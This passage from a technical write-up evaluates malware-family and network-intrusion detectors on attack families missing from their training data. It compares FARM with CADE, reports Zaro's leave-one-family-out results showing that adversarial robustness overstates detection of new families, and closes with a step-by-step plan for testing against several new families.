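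Without vobfus, FARM's detection rate would be 93%. If vobfus supplied half of the new samples, it would be about 57%.

Changes in the known families cause false alarms. FARM flagged 32% of later samples from the eight families it knew, ranging from none for yuner to 72% for upatre. With equal numbers of samples from new families and later samples from known ones, 72% of the flagged samples would come from new families. If only 5% of all samples came from new families, only 12% of the flagged samples would. Some of these false alarms may still be worth an analyst's time, because a changed variant can behave differently from the original.

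The paper also compares FARM with CADE, leaving the detectors' own thresholds in place and adding one new family at a time:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADE | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| FARM | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

FARM has the better F1, but CADE's lowest recall on any family is much higher. The standard deviation of CADE's recall over the eight families is 0.07, so it can't have been below 0.78 on any of them, including vobfus. CADE achieves this partly by flagging more samples overall. A comparison at equal false-alarm rates would show whether it is better at detecting families like vobfus.

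Telling new families apart gets harder as their number grows. Using FARM's features and ten labelled examples of each family gave 87.5% accuracy with three new families, 81.2% with five and 76.8% with eight. The accuracy of random guessing also falls, from 33% with three families to 12.5% with eight.

### Network attacks left out one family at a time

Intrusion detectors usually have a different task, which is to raise an alarm for any attack, known or new, and ignore harmless traffic. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested how well they do this when an attack family is missing from training.

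The data were 1.7 million network flows, each summarising a connection in 82 numbers such as packet sizes and timings. Zaro used a corrected version of a common dataset and removed duplicates. Zaro held out each of six attack families in turn and trained four models on harmless traffic and the other five families. The threshold was the score that 1% of separate harmless flows exceeded. Zaro repeated everything with five random seeds.

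The models were a random forest, XGBoost (which adds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors), a small convolutional network and a small transformer. The table shows the share of flows detected when their family was new. DoS attacks flood a server with traffic, and DDoS attacks do so from many machines.

| New family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
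|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| DDoS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scanning | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Mean over families | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

All four models detected at least 99.9% of attacks from families they had trained on. The botnet and web attack rows are unreliable because they are based on 221 and 32 test flows per seed.

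A single run could have been badly misleading, because the random forest detected over 80% of port scans with two of the seeds and under 26% with the other three. AUROC was also misleading. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on port scans but detected only 10% of them, because most scans scored above most harmless traffic but below its most unusual 1%.

XGBoost's average of 40.2% gives each family equal weight. Weighting families by their number of test flows raises the average to 70.0%, because most of the flows are DoS or DDoS.

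Detectors trained only on harmless traffic did worse on average. An isolation forest, which looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest, averaged 10.5%, and an autoencoder averaged 4.6%. But the isolation forest caught 61% of port scans, more than any of the four models. It could therefore provide a useful second score, if the two detectors together stay within the false-alarm limit.

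### Robustness doesn't predict detection of new families

Researchers sometimes alter known attacks slightly and use the results as a substitute for new ones. Zaro originally planned to do the same and added the left-out families only to check that the substitute worked, but it didn't.

The altered flows changed only in 42 features that an attacker can influence, and the largest changes that counted towards the robustness score roughly doubled a typical feature. Each model's score is its detection rate under the most damaging type of change:

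| Model | Altered known attacks | New families |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% |

Robustness overstates detection of new families by 24 to 72 percentage points. It correctly ranks the tree-based models above the neural networks, but it can't separate the first two rows, where detection differs by a factor of almost two, and it puts the two neural networks in the wrong order. With only four models, the rank correlation of 0.60 is weak evidence of any relationship. Blends of two known attacks were no better as a substitute, because the models detected between 71% and 95% of them.

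A slightly modified flow stays close to the original attack, but a new family may lie far from it. Robustness to small changes therefore doesn't measure how well a detector finds new families. It is still worth testing because attackers do modify known attacks.

For three of the models, the gap on a second dataset was again 16 to 68 points. But results for individual families changed a lot. XGBoost detected 4% of new password-guessing attacks on the first dataset and 100% on the second. A family's name is therefore a poor guide to how hard its attacks will be to detect on another network.

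Leaving out one family at a time can be too easy a test of how a detector handles several new families. DDoS was probably easy to detect because DoS stayed in the training data, and it might be much harder to detect if both were new. In contrast, removing vobfus's relatives made it stand out. A known relative helps a detector that looks for attacks but hurts one that looks for new families. A test with several new families should therefore leave out related families both one at a time and together.

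### Plan a test with several new families

Time order matters for the known families as well. *AndroTruth* (2025), an Android malware benchmark based on experts' reports, separates later samples into known and new families. Across three split years, two classifiers correctly labelled only 8% to 33% of the later samples from known families. In Zaro's data, a threshold set on earlier traffic for a 1% false-alarm rate produced a rate of 1.4% to 1.6% on later traffic.

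The following plan is for a classifier that knows 15 malware families. The months and proportions are examples to adapt:

1. Sort all samples by the date someone first saw them. Train on January to June, set the threshold on July, and test on August and September. Choose and scale the features using the first six months only. Check the family names too, because Yang and colleagues found 8,417 samples in one dataset under the family name "high", which came from the phrase "Malicious (High Confidence)".

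2. Keep the same 15 known families and test with 1, 5 and 20 new families, drawing ten different sets of each size. No sample from a new family may appear before August. In a separate experiment, retrain without one family, without a related family, and without both.

3. Make 95% of the test known samples and 5% new ones. In the main test, give the new families equal shares. In a second test, let one family supply half of the new samples, as it might during an outbreak. Collect at least 100 samples per new family. Weights can produce these proportions for a fixed detector, but an adaptive one needs a stream that really has them, in date order.

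4. Set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on the July samples, and don't move it afterwards. Measure the false-alarm rate again in August and September for each known family. In a test of 10,000 samples, a detector that catches 84% of the new ones would flag 420 of them along with 95 known ones. If later variants raised the false-alarm rate to 5%, it would flag 475 known ones, and precision would fall from 82% to 47%.

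5. Report the detection rate for every new family, the worst rate, and the number of families with no flagged samples at all. If analysts work from a ranked list, fix its length in advance, for example at 200 samples, and count how many new families appear in it.

6. Repeat the training with five random seeds and show each result. Run the classifier's softmax score on the same samples at the same false-alarm rate, since it came close to CADE on the Android data and costs almost nothing.
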